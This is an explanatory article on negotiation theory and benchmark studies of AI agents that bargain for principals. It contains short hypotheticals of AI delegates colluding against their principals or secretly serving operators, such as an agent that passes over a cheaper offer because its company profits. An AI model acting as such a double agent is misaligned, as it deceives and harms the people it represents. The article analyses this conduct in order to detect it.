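# Telling joint-gain bargaining by AI delegates apart from collusion against the people they represent

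## Principals, delegates and the deals they can make

People and organisations often let someone else bargain for them. A homeowner hires an estate agent, a company sends its lawyers, and some buyers and sellers now use AI systems. The person or organisation being represented is the principal. The delegate is the human or AI that bargains for the principal and can bind the principal to the result. An AI delegate also has an operator, the company that builds or runs it, and the operator may have its own interests.

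If two delegates bargaining for two principals are open about what each side needs most, they can trade concessions and reach a deal that is better for both principals. But delegates who share information and make concessions freely can also collude against their principals, by agreeing to terms that benefit the delegates or their operators but neither principal. Joint-gain bargaining and collusion can be hard to tell apart from the outside, because in both cases the delegates are frank, each gives something up, and they reach agreement.

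AI delegates already bargain with each other over real goods. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave 69 employees a Claude agent and a $100 budget each. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. For a week, the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without going back to their humans for approval. They made 186 deals worth a total of just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic said it does not think agents should work with so little supervision in the real world.

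The law has long dealt with human delegates. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that an agency relationship begins when two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. The agent then owes a duty of loyalty, so everything it does in that role must be for the principal's benefit. Suppose a buyer sends an agent to get 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, bills the buyer $10,000 and keeps the difference. The agent has broken its duty, even though the buyer got the widgets at the price it expected to pay. The $1,000 is a side benefit, which is something a delegate or its operator gains from a deal and the principal does not.

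### Who the principal is

A human agent's principal is usually easy to identify. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that even when organisations and intermediaries are involved, the law treats each link in the chain as one principal and one agent. An AI agent involves more parties. One company may train the model, another may host it, and a developer may build the agent around it before a user types an instruction.

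AI companies deal with conflicts among these parties by ranking their instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for when OpenAI, developers and users want different things. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how Claude should behave, names Anthropic, "operators" and users as the three types of principal. Claude typically trusts them in roughly that order, although users have some entitlements that operators cannot override. Anthropic uses "operator" in a narrower sense than above, for the businesses and individuals who reach Claude through its programming interface. Under this scheme, someone who sends Claude to buy a car is one principal among several. The agent on the other side of the negotiation is not a principal, even if it is another copy of Claude. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other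 side without representing its interests.

A ranking of instructions doesn't settle whose gain should count when the company behind a delegate profits from a deal. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it for $425 but buys it elsewhere for $450, because the agent's company has an arrangement with that seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. Riedl and Desai also describe an agent with up to $100 to spend on getting a document somewhere by 10 a.m. It picks a $95 courier over a $75 postal service because the post has been unreliable, and the law would probably regard that as reasonable. Both agents stayed within their limits and passed over a lower price, but only the second agent's principal got something for the extra money.

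Commercial arrangements of this sort are easy to set up and hard for a user to see. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, gives the example of a travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones. It also cites Amazon's shopping agent, whose users do not learn how it weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the model providers, advertisers and others who may steer an agent from behind the scenes. An agent that serves them while appearing to serve the user is a "double agent".

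Legal scholars disagree about the remedy. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that developers have a persistent, hidden but incomplete influence over what an agent does, and that agency law has no adequate way to handle them. Lee would adapt the law's existing tools. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would impose a duty of loyalty on AI companies under the common law, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent directly. They want legislation to create the duty and place it on the companies, since software has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages.

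A deal is best judged with a narrow definition of the principal as the party for whom the delegate negotiates, who will pay the price and receive the goods (or the reverse). The operator is not a principal, however much influence it has. If it were, a deal that enriched it at the buyer's expense would look like an ordinary division of gains among principals, and the agent that paid $450 would have done nothing wrong. The definition also works when one company provides both delegates, as in the part of Project Deal that led to real exchanges, where the same Claude model represented every buyer and every seller.

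### A clinic and a supplier

Suppose a clinic wants to buy a machine from a supplier, and each side sends an AI delegate. The delegates have to settle the price, whether delivery is early or late, and whether the warranty is long or short. Venkit, Wu and colleagues at the software company Salesforce studied a similar but larger negotiation in *When Agents Meet* (2026), where buyer and seller agents bargained over ten features of a vehicle purchase, including price, warranty and delivery date.

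The figures for the clinic and the supplier are invented and are in thousands of dollars. The clinic values the machine at 100. Early delivery is worth 30 more to it, and a long warranty 5 more. The machine costs the supplier 70, plus 10 for early delivery and 15 for the long warranty. The clinic's surplus is what the package is worth to it minus the price, and the supplier's surplus is the price minus its costs.

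Either side can also walk away. A principal's best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA, is the best it can get without this deal, and the value of that alternative is the principal's floor. The term comes from Roger Fisher and William Ury's 1981 book *Getting to Yes*, where, according to Wolters Kluwer's *From theory to practice*, they explained it as "the standard against which any proposed agreement should be measured". In the example, each side's alternative is worth 10. The clinic could get a surplus of 10 by buying a different machine from another dealer, and the supplier could do equally well with another customer.

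The value of an alternative depends on more than its price. In *What is BATNA?*, Subramanian describes a homeowner who found an insurance policy at 30% below his insurer's renewal quote and nearly switched. When he compared the coverage limits and exclusions, he found that his existing policy suited him better. Likewise, the clinic's floor of 10 has to reflect everything it cares about in the other dealer's machine, including the delivery date as well as the price.

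Together the two floors determine the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that are better for each side than its alternative. Ivey Business Journal's *How no deal options can drive great deals* illustrates it with a ski condo. If the seller has an offer of $450,000 and the buyer would pay up to $500,000, any price in between suits both. For a machine delivered late with a short warranty, the clinic would pay up to 90 and the supplier would accept no less than 80. With early delivery, the clinic would pay up to 120 and the supplier would accept no less than 90. The zone is then three times as wide, because early delivery adds 30 to the machine's value to the clinic and only 10 to the supplier's cost. The delegates may not see this at first, since each side typically knows only its own end of the zone.

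Here are six deals that the delegates could reach:

| Deal | Delivery | Warranty | Price | Paid to operators | Clinic's surplus | Supplier's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Late | Short | 85 | – | 15 | 15 |
| Traded | Early | Short | 105 | – | 25 | 25 |
| Padded | Early | Long | 117 | – | 18 | 22 |
| Fee | Late | Long | 95 | 4 by each side | 6 | 6 |
| Sell-out | Early | Short | 121 | – | 9 | 41 |
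| Lopsided | Early | Short | 118 | – | 12 | 38 |

In the padded deal, the clinic gets a package worth 100 + 30 + 5 = 135 and pays 117, leaving it with 18. The supplier receives 117 and spends 70 + 10 + 15 = 95, leaving it with 22. The other rows work the same way, except that in the fee deal each side also pays 4 to the delegates' operators.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one principal better off and neither worse off. Moving from the plain deal to the traded deal is a Pareto improvement. The clinic pays 20 more for delivery that is worth 30 more to it, and the supplier receives 20 more for delivery that costs it 10, so each side gains 10. A deal is dominated if another available deal is better for one principal and no worse for the other. The padded deal is dominated because both sides would do better with the traded deal. The padded deal's long warranty costs the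 supplier 15 but is worth only 5 to the clinic.

A change in price alone is never a Pareto improvement, because whatever one side gains the other loses. If the price of the early machine with the short warranty rises from 105 to 118, the supplier gains 13, the clinic loses 13, and the total stays at 50. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of AI bargaining in supply chains, similarly distinguishes creating value from transferring it to the other side. An agent can also destroy value, for example by delaying or by accepting a deal worse for its principal than no deal. The study compares agents with what economic theory predicts for rational bargainers, on the grounds that what matters is whether they advance their principals' interests, not whether they bargain like humans.

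*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that negotiate on behalf of individuals, turns several duties from agency law into events that a program can check. An agent passes on loyalty if it never commits its principal to terms worse than the principal's current limit. If each side's limit is its floor of 10, delegates who agree on the plain deal both pass, even though the traded deal would have given each principal 10 more. The benchmark reports the principal's surplus separately for this reason. It also reports how often agents reach agreement but doesn't treat that rate as a measure of any duty, which seems right because every row of the table is an agreement.

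The clinic does not have all the figures needed to fill in the whole table. It sees the terms its delegate brings back and can work out its own surplus, but it does not know the supplier's costs and may never hear about the deals the delegates passed over.

A disappointing price does not show what caused it either. In two of the four parallel markets that Anthropic ran for Project Deal, a weaker Claude model bargained for some employees. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when the stronger model was selling and $38 when the weaker one was. Stronger models also got better prices on average, so a difference in skill is the likely explanation. If the clinic's delegate returns with early delivery at 118, the supplier may have had the better negotiator, or the two delegates may have colluded. The contract would read the same in both cases. Which of the six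 deals show delegates doing their job, and can anyone tell from the terms alone?

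## How negotiators find gains for both sides

Once the delegates for the clinic and the supplier have settled on a package, they only have to decide whether to set the price at 105 or 118, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Richard Walton and Robert McKersie, who studied labour negotiations, called this distributive bargaining in 1965. They used "integrative bargaining" to mean the search for terms that fit both sides' interests and so leave more to divide, which is what the delegates must do to find the traded deal.

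Chang, Hwang and Krasa (2024), in *Integrative Negotiation*, retell a story from a 1925 lecture by the management theorist Mary Parker Follett. Two sisters each needed an orange but had only one between them, so they cut it in half. They later learned that one needed only the peel and the other only the juice, so each could have had everything she wanted.

Bazerman (2003), in *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, blames missed trades on the assumption that whatever helps one side must hurt the other. That is true of haggling over the price of jewellery in a bazaar, but most business negotiations also involve delivery, service, financing and timing, and the parties seldom care about all of these equally. When Bazerman asked executives why they had missed good trades in a simulated negotiation, they said they hadn't known such trades were possible.

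### From the plain deal to the traded deal

Negotiators often find joint gains by logrolling, which De Dreu (2014) describes as conceding more on less important issues and holding firm on vital ones. The clinic and the supplier can do this because early delivery is worth 30 to the clinic, and the supplier loses only 10 by providing it.

Suppose their delegates have provisionally agreed on the plain deal, with late delivery, a short warranty and a price of 85, which gives each principal a surplus of 15. The clinic's delegate writes that the delivery date matters more to the clinic than the warranty, and asks which would be harder for the supplier to improve. The supplier's delegate replies that the warranty would be harder. Neither message includes a figure, but both delegates now know to try early delivery with a short warranty.

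The clinic's delegate asks how much more the supplier would want for early delivery. The supplier's delegate asks for 25 more, the clinic's delegate offers 15, and they agree on 20, which brings the price to 105. Each principal's surplus is now 25. Any increase between 10 and 30 would have left both principals better off than the plain deal, so in the last two messages the delegates were only deciding how to share the gain.

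The delegates had to reveal the order of their principals' priorities, but they could keep their floors of 10 private, and neither stated exactly what early delivery was worth or cost. The order showed them where a gain might exist, but they needed actual offers to find out whether it did. If early delivery had been worth 8 to the clinic, the clinic would still have ranked it above the long warranty, which is worth 5, but no price it would pay could have covered the supplier's cost of 10. The clinic's offer of 15 also revealed that early delivery was worth at least that much to it.

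Being able to reopen the price also mattered. If the delegates had permanently fixed it at 85 before discussing delivery, the supplier would have refused to deliver early, because it would have paid 10 and received nothing in return. De Dreu therefore recommends making offers that cover several issues at once rather than settling the issues one by one.

A delegate that simply gives way will not find the best trade either. In a meta-analysis that De Dreu cites, negotiators reached better agreements for both sides when they cared strongly about both their own outcome and the other side's. If the clinic's delegate had accepted late delivery, nobody would have discovered how cheaply the supplier could deliver earlier.

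### Other ways to find joint gains

**Adding issues.** If the delegates had discussed only the price of a machine delivered late with a short warranty, the two sides' combined surplus could not have exceeded 30. Adding delivery to the negotiation raises the maximum to 50. Including the warranty as well doesn't raise it further, because the long warranty costs more than it is worth.

Extra issues also make bargaining harder. *When less is more* (Arnold and O'Connor) reports two studies in which negotiators with more issues to resolve aimed lower for themselves and understood the other side's interests less accurately. Extra issues make the search harder for software too. With *n* issues that each have two options, there are 2ⁿ possible packages, and a program may have to check them all when the value of one term depends on another. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*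 (Robu and Klein, 2025) reduces the work by grouping issues that affect one another. For 100 issues, a full search covers more than 10³⁰ packages, but about 336 million evaluations are enough if the issues fall into five groups of 20 linked by six shared issues.

Delegates can also use a disagreement about the future by writing a contingent contract, whose terms depend on what happens. Suppose the supplier is 90% sure it can deliver early, while the clinic thinks the chance is 50%. The clinic expects the machine to be worth 115 on average, so at a fixed price of 105 its expected surplus is 10, and it would prefer the plain deal.

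The delegates could instead set a price of 110 if the machine arrives early and 80 if it arrives late. The clinic's surplus is then 20 in both cases. The supplier spends 80 on the attempt whatever happens, so by its own estimate its expected surplus is 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 80 − 80 = 27, which is 2 more than at the fixed price. If the clinic's estimate is right, the supplier's expected surplus is 15, the same as in the plain deal. A contract like this works only if both sides can see whether the event that sets the price has happened. Lax and Sebenius (2006) trace the systematic study of how differences can shape a deal to Sebenius's work in the early 1980s and their 1986 book, *The Manager as Negotiator*.

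**Several offers of equal value.** Bazerman suggests making three very different offers at once, all equally profitable to the side that makes them. The clinic's delegate might offer these packages, each of which gives the clinic a surplus of 25:

| Offer | Price | Clinic's surplus | Supplier's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery, short warranty | 75 | 25 | 5 |
| Early delivery, short warranty | 105 | 25 | 25 |
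| Early delivery, long warranty | 110 | 25 | 15 |

The supplier's delegate will prefer the second offer, and its choice shows which offer creates the most joint gain without anyone stating their costs. The clinic's delegate does give some information away, because if the other delegate realises that the clinic values all three offers equally, it can work out from the prices that early delivery is worth 30 to the clinic and the long warranty 5. It still can't tell the smallest surplus the clinic would accept.

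**Post-settlement settlements.** In *Post-settlement settlements* (1985), Howard Raiffa, a pioneer of negotiation analysis, proposed that parties keep looking for a better deal after they have agreed. As Bazerman describes it, the negotiators hire a third party to look for an agreement that is better for both. Either negotiator can veto the proposal, and the original deal then stands. Weiss, in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, describes the basic step as a pause in which the parties ask each other whether they can improve the deal.

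Both sides can be candid more safely once they have an agreement. After the clinic and supplier sign the plain deal, each is sure of a surplus of 15, and neither can still exploit the other's willingness to settle for 10. If they had signed the padded deal instead, a third party who knew both sides' figures could propose the traded deal, and both principals would gain. This procedure would not help the clinic under the lopsided deal, because the package is already the best available and any lower price would hurt the supplier, which would veto it. The veto is safer with the principals than with their delegates, because delegates whose operators profit from the fee deal would have a reason to block a better one.

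### Why candour is risky

Suppose the clinic's delegate had revealed that early delivery was worth 30 and that the clinic's best alternative would give it a surplus of 10. The supplier's delegate could then have worked out that the clinic would pay up to 120, and held out for 118. The result would be the lopsided deal, which leaves the clinic 13 worse off than the traded deal.

Lax and Sebenius called this problem the negotiator's dilemma in their 1986 book. Negotiators need to share information to create value, but the other side can use that information to claim the value. The next table shows the dilemma in the example. An open delegate reveals its principal's figures, while a guarded one conceals them and exploits what it learns. Each cell lists the clinic's surplus first.

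| | Supplier's delegate is open | Supplier's delegate is guarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinic's delegate is open** | 25, 25 | 12, 38 |
| **Clinic's delegate is guarded** | 38, 12 | 15, 15 |

If both delegates are guarded, they never discover the trade and end up with the plain deal. Yet the clinic does better with a guarded delegate whether the supplier's delegate is open (38 instead of 25) or guarded (15 instead of 12). The supplier is in the same position. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both delegates had been open.

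Revealing only the order of priorities avoids most, but not all, of the danger. Once the supplier's delegate knows that the clinic cares about delivery, it can pretend that early delivery is very expensive. If it claims a cost of 25 and insists on 28 more, the clinic gains 2 from the trade and the supplier gains 18. De Dreu notes that negotiators who fear exploitation may share nothing and dismiss what the other side shares. When trust is low, Bazerman advises giving away a little information about possible trades and seeing whether the other side does the same.

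Experiments with human negotiators support the view that exchanging information helps both sides. In *Team negotiation*, Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996) compared teams with individuals and found that joint profit rose when at least one side was a team. When a team took part, the parties exchanged more information and judged each other's interests more accurately. Teams of friends found fewer of the agreements that benefit both sides than other teams did.

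### When private limits block a deal

Even very skilled bargainers can't always avoid losses from private information. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a buyer and a seller of a single item. Their theorem rests on several conditions:

- Each side knows its own limit, meaning the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept, but knows only the range and the probabilities of the other's.
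- The two limits are statistically independent, and any value within each range is possible.
- The ranges overlap, so a trade might or might not benefit both sides.
- Both sides care only about their expected gain in money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that the sale goes through whenever the buyer's limit is above the seller's, unless an outsider puts in money or one side has to take part at an expected loss. This applies to ordinary haggling as well as formal procedures, because a mediator could reproduce any result the two sides would reach by haggling by asking both for their limits under rules that give neither a reason to lie.

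The difficulty is that making honesty worthwhile costs money. For the machine with late delivery and a short warranty, the clinic's limit is 90 and the supplier's is 80. If their reports affect the price, the clinic has a reason to understate its limit and the supplier to overstate its own. A mediator could remove both incentives by charging the clinic the supplier's limit, 80, and paying the supplier the clinic's limit, 90, but someone would have to supply the missing 10. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other scheme eliminates the average shortfall without giving up some worthwhile trades.

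The loss can be large. Suppose both limits are equally likely to fall anywhere between 60 and 110. The procedure with the highest expected gains then allows a sale only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 12.5, a quarter of the range. About 44% of worthwhile sales fall through, but these are the least valuable ones and account for only about 16% of the possible gains. The clinic and supplier would fail to make a sale because their limits are only 10 apart, even though a price of 85 would be 5 better than its limit for each of them.

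With early delivery, the buyer's limit is 120 and the seller's is 90. In a range of the same width, a gap of 30 is easily enough for a sale, so finding a better package makes agreement more likely as well as more valuable. If both sides know from the start that every possible buyer's limit is higher than every possible seller's, the ranges no longer overlap, so the theorem doesn't apply and any price between the two ranges would be acceptable to both.

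Two delegates that never lie but may keep their limits private can both serve their principals well and still miss a worthwhile deal, because each lacks information the other has. If both had to state their true limits and split the difference, they would never miss one. But each principal would then have a reason to give its own delegate a false limit, so the same problem would arise when principals instruct their delegates.

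### When searching for a better deal is worth it

Chang and colleagues set private information aside and ask when two parties will look for a better deal at all. In their model, the parties first investigate an alternative to the status quo together, and both know everything they learn. They then divide any surplus they find. A party's bargaining power is the share of the surplus it can secure, and its negotiation ability is higher when it needs fewer resources to learn.

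Chang and colleagues' main example comes from Iraq after the fall of Saddam Hussein, where an oil company and local farmers came close to armed conflict over land. A government official discovered that the farmers needed the land immediately, because they had already planted crops, while the company would need it only after exploration. The paper assigns simple payoffs to the options. Evicting the farmers gives the farmers 0 and the company 400. Letting them farm for a few years gives them 100 and the company 500 if farming and the company's work don't interfere with each other, and gives both sides 0 if they do.

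If *p* is the probability that the activities don't interfere, letting the farmers stay is worth 600*p* in total. That beats eviction only if *p* is above 2/3. At first both sides think *p* is 1/2, so without investigation the company would evict the farmers. Investigation is useful because it might raise *p* above 2/3, in which case each side gets its status quo payoff plus its share of 600*p* − 400.

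A party gains more from searching when it has more bargaining power, and searching is easier for it when it has more negotiation ability. Chang and colleagues multiply bargaining power by negotiation ability to get what they call negotiation affinity. Their main result is that the outcome of the search depends on how the two sides' affinities compare. If they are equal, both sides want the same amount of investigation, and a single outcome is best for both. If they differ, the side with the higher affinity wants to learn more than the other. If one side's affinity is too low, that side won't take part, and the search doesn't happen.

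With equal abilities and 40% of the bargaining power, the farmers are willing to investigate if *p* starts between 0.394 and 0.878, which includes 1/2. With 20%, the range shrinks to between 0.528 and 0.788, which no longer includes 1/2, so they refuse. The company would still like to investigate, but its greater bargaining power has left it with only the payoff from eviction. A better alternative for the company can have the same effect. If eviction is worth 460 to the company instead of 400, the farmers refuse even with 40% of the power, although their own payoffs are unchanged.

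The clinic faces a smaller version of this problem. Early delivery could add 20 to the total surplus, but if the clinic's delegate expects the supplier to take 19, it has little reason to check whether early delivery is feasible. The delegates may then sign the plain deal, and both would be acting sensibly for their principals. A principal that sends the toughest possible delegate may therefore get less.

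Chang and colleagues derive these results from assumptions, and the experimental evidence they cite for the role of ability is weak. In a 1975 experiment by Dean Pruitt and Steven Lewis, 67% of pairs of more complex thinkers reached an agreement that required joint search, compared with 46% of pairs of less complex thinkers. The experiment had only 25 pairs, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

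### Lose-lose agreements

Negotiators can also go wrong when, unlike in the cases so far, both sides want the same thing. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and found that people with compatible interests often don't notice the compatibility and agree to terms that are worse for both than another readily available option. They named this the lose-lose effect.

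In one such test, whose design Bazerman describes, Leigh Thompson gave pairs of negotiators eight issues to settle. On two of them, both sides preferred the same outcome, so neither could gain by missing it. Still, 39% of pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two issues. Many of those who did agree on it thought they had beaten the other side.

The clinic and supplier could make the same mistake. Suppose the supplier's warehouse is full, so early delivery saves it 10 instead of costing it 10. The clinic's delegate assumes the supplier wants to deliver late and accepts a late date to keep the price at 85. Early delivery at the same price would have raised the clinic's surplus from 15 to 45 and the supplier's from 15 to 25.

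Overlooking shared interests is a separate error from failing to see a possible trade. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found that negotiators who wrongly saw a fixed total to divide were not especially likely to overlook shared interests. Negotiators who learned about the other side's interests early earned more than those who learned late. But Thompson and Hrebec report that people sometimes accept the worse outcome even when they know their interests are compatible.

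Suspicion of the other side can make such mistakes harder to correct. In a 1990 study that Bazerman describes, Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked people to assess an arms reduction proposal. When the researchers attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% thought it strongly favoured the Soviet Union. When they attributed the same proposal to Ronald Reagan, only 27% thought it favoured the Soviet Union, and 45% thought it was equally good for both sides. A delegate that discounts offers because they come from the other side may reject a change its principal needs.

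Loyal delegates could reach the padded deal through similar misjudgements. The supplier's delegate might include the long warranty because it assumes every clinic insists on one, and the clinic's delegate might accept it as a generous concession without checking how much it adds to the price. Both principals would then be worse off than under the traded deal. The contract would look the same if the delegates had added the warranty because an operator earned a commission on it.

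## How well AI delegates find joint gains

Researchers have put AI delegates through tens of thousands of test negotiations in which the delegates had nothing to gain from letting their principals down. The results show how often a delegate that is trying to do its job still gets a poor deal. In some of these deals both principals could have done better, in some one principal gained at the other's expense, and in some one principal would have been better off with no deal.

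### Agreements that leave gains behind

In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a test called AgenticPay from 160 buying and selling tasks. The tasks cover online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals, and range from one buyer facing one seller to markets with several of each. The same model plays both sides, but each delegate knows only its own principal's price limit and how much that principal values the other terms, such as the length of a lease. Every message contains a complete contract, and the delegates have a deal when both propose the same one.

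The delegates nearly always agreed. Depending on the model, between 0.6% and 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, and the average negotiation ended within seven of the 20 rounds available.

Liu and colleagues judge the terms by dividing each side's gain by the largest total gain that any contract could have produced. If the two fractions add up to 1, the contract is on the efficient frontier, where no other contract would have created more value. They count a deal as reaching the frontier if the sum is within 0.05 of 1. Since the price doesn't affect the sum, a very unequal deal can still be on the frontier.

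The researchers set a separate cut-off for fairness, requiring the product of the two fractions to be at least 0.20. The highest possible product is 0.25, when the two sides split the maximum gain equally. A deal on the frontier passes if each side gets at least 28% of the gain.

The same measures apply to the clinic and the supplier. Their best package gives them a total surplus of 50, which is 30 more than their alternatives are worth together.

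| Deal | Clinic's gain over its floor | Supplier's gain over its floor | Share of the maximum gain | On the frontier? | Passes the fairness cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 5 | 33% | No | No (0.03) |
| Traded | 15 | 15 | 100% | Yes | Yes (0.25) |
| Padded | 8 | 12 | 67% | No | No (0.11) |
| Lopsided | 2 | 28 | 100% | Yes | No (0.06) |
| Sell-out | −1 | 31 | Invalid | – | – |
| Fee | −4 | −4 | Invalid | – | – |

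AgenticPay treats the last two deals as invalid because at least one side ends up below its floor.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the frontier more often than any other model, in 21.2% of its deals, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%. But many of Claude's efficient deals were lopsided, and only 8% to 9% of either model's deals were both efficient and fair. Depending on the model, the average deal captured 57% to 67% of the maximum gain. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, at 67%, so its typical deal wasted about as much as the padded deal does.

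These are mostly missed gains, but the delegates' bargaining may not account for all of them. In markets with several buyers or sellers, Liu and colleagues take the maximum from the best possible pairing, so two delegates could find the best contract for their own principals and still fall short of that maximum. The delegates were also told to keep their principals' preferences confidential. The clinic's and supplier's delegates found the traded deal by telling each other which terms mattered most, which a delegate strictly following that instruction can't do.

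Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found smaller losses in *PieArena*, which included human negotiators for comparison. They adapted exercises from business school negotiation courses and measured each side's gain over what it would get without a deal. The choice of baseline matters because the padded deal produces 40 of a possible 50 in total surplus (80%), but only 20 of the 30 that the principals could gain by dealing with each other (67%).

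In a job-offer negotiation with several issues, 23 pairs of trained students captured 87% of the available gain on average. Two copies of GPT-5 captured 96%, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 captured 80%, and two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash captured 75%. The researchers then added software that made each model track what the other side seemed to want and plan each round. With this software, Claude's average rose to 90%, and no model did significantly worse than the students.

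Good arithmetic doesn't seem to be essential for finding trades. Grok-3 got its calculations right only about 15% of the time in Zhu and colleagues' other scenarios, yet it did about as well as the students in the job-offer negotiation, and better than them when it had the added software.

### Comparison with ideal bargainers

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* uses a theoretical benchmark instead of a human one. A buyer and a seller negotiate an order quantity and a total payment. The quantity determines their joint profit, and the payment divides it. The buyer knows whether demand will be high or low, while the seller thinks the two are equally likely. The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does as well as it can given its beliefs about the other and updates those beliefs after each offer.

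The nine AI models reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the maximum joint profit, leaving aside the cost of delay. Poor terms on otherwise profitable contracts caused almost two-thirds of the shortfall. Failed negotiations caused about a quarter, and in these both principals missed a deal that could have benefited them. The models took 2.98 rounds on average, while bargainers in equilibrium would agree after 1.25.

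Delay also lowers both principals' profits. When the study reduces profits for each extra round, the delegates' share of the maximum falls to 66.2%, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. The 66.2% figure depends heavily on the size of the reduction per round. Because AI delegates can exchange offers in seconds, the study treats it as a stress test. The most capable models took the most rounds but captured 98.9% of the maximum before discounting, compared with 91.0% for the least capable.

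The delegates did much better here than in AgenticPay, probably in part because they knew more. Their instructions included the payoff formulas, the seller's costs and the retail price, so the level of demand was the only secret. In AgenticPay, each delegate had to discover the other side's priorities. The studies used different models and tasks, but the comparison suggests that AI delegates may be better at calculating a good trade than at discovering that one exists.

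### Contracts for an uncertain future

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had three newer models negotiate catering contracts in ordinary language: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. The supplier buys ingredients and delivers dishes over 11 weeks of alternating payment and production. In the harder versions, ingredient prices fluctuate, food spoils and deliveries go missing, and only the supplier sees this happen.

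Contingent terms could help both sides cope when the supplier falls short. A contract might let the supplier substitute a dish of equal value, make up the shortfall in the next delivery or accept a smaller payment. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but none of the contracts included such terms.

When there was no uncertainty, some of the contracts were on the efficient frontier. The models did worse in the two most uncertain versions, where the average contract benefited both sides in only three of the nine pairings of models in one version and seven of the nine in the other. A simple program did better by starting with ambitious demands and gradually lowering them towards the value of its alternative. The program had no access to the other side's private information, so the AI models could also have found better contracts without that information.

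When Sajja and colleagues told the models to consider contingent terms, the models included them, but the contracts were hardly more likely to be fulfilled. A contingent term has to fit the problem. Early delivery was worth 30 to the clinic, so its contingent contract lowered the price by 30 if the machine arrived late. A discount of 3 would also have been a contingent term, but it would have left the clinic with nearly all of the risk.

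In roughly 14% to 32% of negotiations, depending on the model, suppliers' delegates also rejected a feasible proposal that was better than the one they later accepted. Raiffa proposed searching for improvements after a contract is signed, and such a search could start by comparing the contract with the offers the delegates rejected.

### Deals worse than no deal

Some delegates accepted contracts that left their principals worse off than walking away. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, this happened in 19.2% of negotiations between the least capable models, despite instructions to reject any contract that would lose money. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the most capable models. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 36.2%.

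The study attributes these deals to miscalculation. In 109 of 138 cases, the buyer's delegate agreed to pay more than the goods would bring in on average, and in the other 29 the seller's delegate accepted less than its costs. The delegates often sounded confident while making these mistakes. Someone who saw only the contract might suspect that the buyer's delegate was secretly working for the seller.

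An overpayment is mainly a transfer, though the study classes such deals as destroying value. The sell-out deal leaves the clinic below its floor, but the total surplus is still 50. The study's figures fit this pattern. Buyers lost money in 5.1% of deals and sellers in 1.4%. These add up to the 6.5% of deals in which at least one side lost, so almost no deal can have lost money for both sides, the way the fee deal does for the clinic and the supplier.

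More capable models don't always avoid bad deals. In Sajja and colleagues' catering negotiations, 15.1% of contracts failed to benefit both sides, although all three models were recent and strong. A contract whose value depends on future prices and spoilage is harder for a delegate to judge than a fixed payment, which it can easily check against a known cost.

AgenticPay probably produced many such deals too. Gemini 3.1 Pro's contracts captured 67% of the maximum gain on average, but the figure drops to 54% when Liu and colleagues count failed negotiations and deals below either side's limit as zero. Only 0.6% of its negotiations ran out of time, so the most likely explanation for the drop is that more than a tenth ended on terms below one side's limit.

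In PieArena, by contrast, every model respected its principal's alternative at least 95% of the time. But Zhu and colleagues had screened out models that couldn't walk away from a negotiation with no acceptable deal, so the rate for AI delegates in general is probably lower.

### Gains at the other principal's expense

Anthropic used Project Deal's four parallel markets to measure what people gained from having a stronger delegate. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The delegates made 782 deals in all.

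For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences were sizeable given the median price of $12, and they were transfers from one principal to the other. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Those deals may have benefited both sides, but we can't tell from the prices whether they did.

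People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's. That difference could be due to chance, but with so few people, the survey could also have missed a real preference. These employees could compare their results from all four markets, whereas a principal normally sees only one.

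Employees who told their delegates to bargain aggressively sold their goods for about $6 more, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. After accounting for that, Anthropic found no significant benefit from aggressive instructions for either buyers or sellers.

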